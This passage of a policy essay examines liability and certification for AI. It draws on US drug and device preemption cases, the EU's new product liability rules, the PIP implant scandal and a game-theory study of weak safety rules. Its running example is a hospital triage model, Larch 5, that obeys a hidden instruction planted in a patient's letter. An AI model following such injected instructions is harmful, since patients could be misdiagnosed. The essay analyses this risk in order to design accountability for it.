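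The best argument for this is that AI is becoming a platform like electricity or the telephone, and victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and Ball points out that almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He also expects injured people to sue the richest company in the chain rather than the one most at fault. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on a model from Anthropic. If the agent had done harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target. Randomly chosen jurors would write the first safety standards for AI, based on the peculiar facts of whichever case came first. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates he cites, victims receive about half of the money, compared with 85% under the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

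Ball also offers weaker versions. The protection could stop above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, or it could be a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care.

It is unclear whether even the full version would cover the man with chest pain. Neither the hospital nor the triage company misused the model, and the person who planted the sentence was not a user in the ordinary sense. If Larch 5 had misread his notes instead, nobody would have misused it. The comparison with telephones is also weaker here, because a phone network only carries a fraudster's words, whereas Larch 5 acted on an instruction that its developer had trained it to ignore.

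Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation take the opposite position, saying in almost identical words that complying with a federal regime should not in itself create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. Anthropic is therefore turning down a protection it could expect to enjoy.

Neither document argues the point at length, but the case is strong. The federal tests under discussion cover a few catastrophic risks, so a broad immunity would protect companies against claims about risks that nobody had tested. Standards also go out of date, and a company that can't be sued gains little from exceeding them. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years, so it is unwise to rely on their goodwill. Certification also doesn't compensate people who are injured.

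While testing is this immature, it is better that certificates not confer immunity from liability. A jury can still treat a certificate as evidence of care without having to treat it as proof. The legal presumption that would spare a medical regulator from repeating a test can also remain, because it governs how officials spend their time and shouldn't defeat a patient's claim.

### Why approval blocked one American lawsuit and not another

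In American courts, federal approval affects an injured patient's claim differently for devices and drugs. The Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter for widening arteries. In 1996 a doctor used one on Charles Riegel, although the label advised against using it in arteries as diseased as his, and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. It burst, and Riegel needed an emergency bypass. The court held that the FDA's approval of the catheter barred his claims that its design and label were unsafe, without considering whether they were.

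In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let stand a jury verdict against a drug maker, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. In 2000 a physician assistant injected Wyeth's nausea drug, Phenergan, directly into a vein of Diana Levine, a professional musician. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned about arteries but did not tell clinicians to use a drip, which removes almost all of the risk. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million before deductions.

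The main difference is in the statutes. When Congress gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1976, it barred states from setting device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The court read "requirements" to include the duties that people enforce through lawsuits. Congress has never passed such a clause for prescription drugs.

Medtronic also had less freedom to act than Wyeth. It needed the FDA's permission for any change that affected its catheter's safety, whereas Wyeth could have strengthened its warning at once and asked for approval afterwards. The law also made Wyeth responsible for its label at all times. The FDA had given the two dangers different amounts of attention. It spends an average of 1,200 hours on an application for full device approval, but the court found no sign that it had considered and rejected a stronger warning against injecting Phenergan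 directly.

*Riegel* protects fewer companies than it seems to. Most devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an older device, and the Supreme Court had already held that this lighter review does not block claims. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave full approval to 32. Even if a device has full approval, a patient can sue if state law provides damages for breaking the FDA's rules.

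Both decisions contain arguments that apply to AI. Justice Scalia wrote in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved. The same problem would arise with a triage assistant that catches forty heart attacks and misses one. Justice Ginsburg replied that Congress had acted to protect patients after a series of device failures, had created no other compensation for them, and was unlikely to have abolished their lawsuits without comment. A year later, the majority in *Levine* observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about their own products, and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards. There had been at least 20 reports of amputations like Levine's since the 1960s.

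A frontier model is more like the drug, because its developer usually hears of failures first and can change a filter within days, and no regulator has 1,200 hours for every product built on the model. The trial judge in Levine's case sensibly told jurors that they could consider Wyeth's compliance with the FDA's requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warnings adequate. A judge could give the same instruction about the Larch 5 certificate, which is good evidence about hidden instructions but no evidence about medical accuracy.

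### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union makes companies liable for defective products even if they were careful. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. Products sold earlier stay under the old rules unless somebody modifies them substantially.

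Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a hospital's computers or over the internet. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. In Europe, the man with chest pain could sue the triage company, the developer of Larch 5 or both, and each could owe him full compensation. Whichever company paid could try to recover a share from the other, but neither could use a contract to escape its liability to him. He would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult, the court could presume that the product was defective, as long as that was at least likely.

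Certification would protect the companies less than they might hope. A court will take compliance with safety rules into account, but compliance is a complete defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. If a company breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that its product was defective. A triage company that connected a sixth tool could face that presumption if European law made the conditions of use mandatory.

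The developer of Larch 5 could argue that the triage company's product design was at fault. In most countries it could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence would be difficult here, because Larch 5's certificate records that the model obeyed one hidden instruction in 5,000.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it won't help someone wrongly turned down by a bank's mortgage adviser. It also doesn't make certifiers liable, so an injured person who wants compensation from one has to rely on national law, as thousands of women did after a scandal over breast implants.

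### The implant maker that deceived its certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. European law required a notified body to assess the company before it could sell them, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV examined the design file and the quality system, meaning PIP's procedures for making and testing implants. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

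The design specified a medical-grade gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper mixture based on industrial silicone. Its staff hid the evidence before the visits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP collapsed, and in 2013 a court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

With the manufacturer bankrupt, many women sought compensation from the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the substitution if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Her case reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look through business records. But once they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take every necessary step. The court added that their work was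 meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a failure makes them liable to those patients. The German courts dismissed Schmitt's claim.

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in October 2018 and sent the case, which involved about 2,700 women, to the Paris Court of Appeal. That court found in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. One clue TÜV had missed was that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making.

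If a certifier must act only once it becomes suspicious, it has a reason not to look very hard. (The Grenfell cladding certificate also relied on what the manufacturer chose to hand over.) EU law now requires notified bodies to visit device makers unannounced at least once every five years and check samples. For Larch 5, the top-level regulator could buy access while posing as an ordinary hospital customer and check that the model on sale behaves like the one it certified.

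A public certifier in the United States would be harder to sue than TÜV. After a fire aboard a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people in 1973, families and the airline sued the government over its certification of the aircraft. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1984 because the law protects officials' policy choices, including how many spot checks to make. Four years later, the Court allowed a claim that regulators had licensed a polio vaccine without receiving test data that their own rules required. The same line would be reasonable for AI: a regulator should be liable for skipping a test that its rules require, but if it had to pay damages for every honest judgement that turned out wrong, it would certify very little.

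### When a rule on one company makes the product less safe

Regulating or suing only one company in the chain also changes what the others do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this using a game between a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one market.

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one company, both or neither.
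2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist raises the model's safety from zero to *g*, at a cost of *g*².
4. The specialist sees *g*, raises safety to its final level *s* at a cost of (*s* − *g*)², and sells the product. Safer products earn more, and in the simplest version the revenue equals *s*.

Either company can walk away if it would lose money. With an even split, the profits are

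generalist: *s*/2 − *g*²; specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)².

Without any rule, the specialist's best choice is to add 0.25 units of safety, whatever the generalist has done. Any safety the generalist leaves out is therefore missing from the final product, which reduces the generalist's revenue. The generalist's best choice is also to add 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, a level the companies were already exceeding. The generalist can then do nothing and let the specialist supply the whole 0.49. The generalist loses a little revenue but saves its entire cost, so it comes out ahead. The specialist barely breaks even, but that is still better for it than walking away.

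| Rule (with revenue split evenly) | Generalist's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

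If the companies split revenue evenly, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the specialist does nearly all the safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum on the specialist alone will lower safety. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the generalist takes a larger share. They also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect.

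Rules on both companies can leave both better off, as the last row of the table shows. Each would gain if both did more, but without a rule neither can trust the other to do so. Once the generalist has done its extra work, the specialist earns more by breaking its promise to do more. A binding minimum on both companies' work prevents this.

This result may not fully apply to Larch 5. The game assumes that safety is a single quantity and that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out, but the triage company can't retrain Larch 5. Where only the frontier developer can do the safety work, a strict rule on hospital products would force it to do that work or lose the sale. The game also doesn't let the specialist switch to a competitor's model, as a real one could. A frontier developer that sells to every industry may not change its plans because of one rule for hospitals,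 but it might if every sector made similar rules for products and nobody made any for models, which is roughly the direction of British policy.

The effect remains even if safety work is more expensive for the specialist. If each unit costs the specialist ten times as much, safety is 0.275 without a rule, and setting a minimum of 0.17 for the specialist lowers safety to 0.17. The specialist still complies because it would rather accept almost no profit than give up.

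One of the three researchers acknowledges in Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the game doesn't compare liability with audits or taxes. The article compares regulating only downstream companies to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. The fairly modest lesson for a chain of certificates is that lawmakers who make the triage company responsible for the finished product should also hold the frontier developer to the properties in its certificate.

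### Keeping certified companies careful

A sensible division would make each party pay for what it controls:

| What went wrong | Who should pay in the end |
|---|---|
| The frontier developer hid or misreported test results | The frontier developer, plus a penalty |
| The model fails more often than certified, though nobody lied | The frontier developer |
| The product broke a condition of use | The triage company |
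| The assistant misjudged a symptom, which no guarantee covers | The triage company |
| The regulator skipped a test that its own rules required | The regulator, for a share |
| The model fails no more often than certified, and one instruction got through | A compensation fund |

The patient shouldn't have to work out which row he is in. As in Europe, he should be able to claim the full amount from either company and leave them to settle their shares. The fund would be cheap. Suppose 200 hospitals each see 300 emergency patients a day, every patient brings one letter, and 1 letter in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, making about 2,190 malicious letters a year. If the model follows the instruction in 1 of every 1,000 malicious letters and each failure does $2 million of harm, the yearly cost is about $4.4 million, or 20 cents a patient. The frontier developer could pay this as a levy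 that falls when its model's measured failure rate falls, giving it a reason to do better than the certificate requires.

Lying has to cost more than it earns. If hiding a bad test result is worth $20 million to a developer and the chance of getting caught is 10%, a fine deters it only if

0.1 × fine > $20 million,

so the fine has to be more than $200 million. Anthropic proposes a ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements, and penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. That should work against a giant, but a bankrupt company pays no fine, as PIP's patients found.

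Unannounced checks are therefore at least as important as fines. If they raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $40 million is enough. Anthropic would also require anonymous channels for employees and contractors to report problems, and would ban retaliation against them. This could be the cheapest measure, since some of PIP's staff knew about the silicone for years while the certifier did not.

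Small companies need insurance as well. Say the triage company is worth $5 million, and a serious defect in its product would do $40 million of harm. Another $1 million of testing would cut the chance of that defect from 15% to 5%. The testing prevents $4 million of expected harm, but the company can't lose more than it has, so it saves only

0.10 × $5 million = $0.5 million

and has no financial reason to pay for the tests. If the law requires it to insure against the full $40 million, a fairly priced premium falls by $4 million when it does the testing. This works only if the insurer can see what the company has done, and a certificate with clear conditions of use gives the insurer something to check. Insurance can also dry up. In the 1980s, as Ball recounts, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even local governments unable to afford cover, or sometimes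 to get it at all. A cap on what each company must insure, with a public fund above it, would make the market more stable.

Some duties should continue regardless of the certificate. The triage company must keep confirming that it meets the conditions of use, and the hospital must keep nurses who are able to disagree with the assistant. The frontier developer should be responsible for its model at all times, as Wyeth was for its label. If it learns in March that Larch 5 follows instructions in white text one time in fifty, it should tell the regulator and its customers that day, even though the certificate runs until the end of August. If it keeps quiet, it should not be able to use the certificate as a defence against claims from anyone hurt afterwards. Once the developer has given the warning, the triage company can no longer rely on the certificate for letters containing white text, and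 has to remove that text or stop the assistant from reading those letters.
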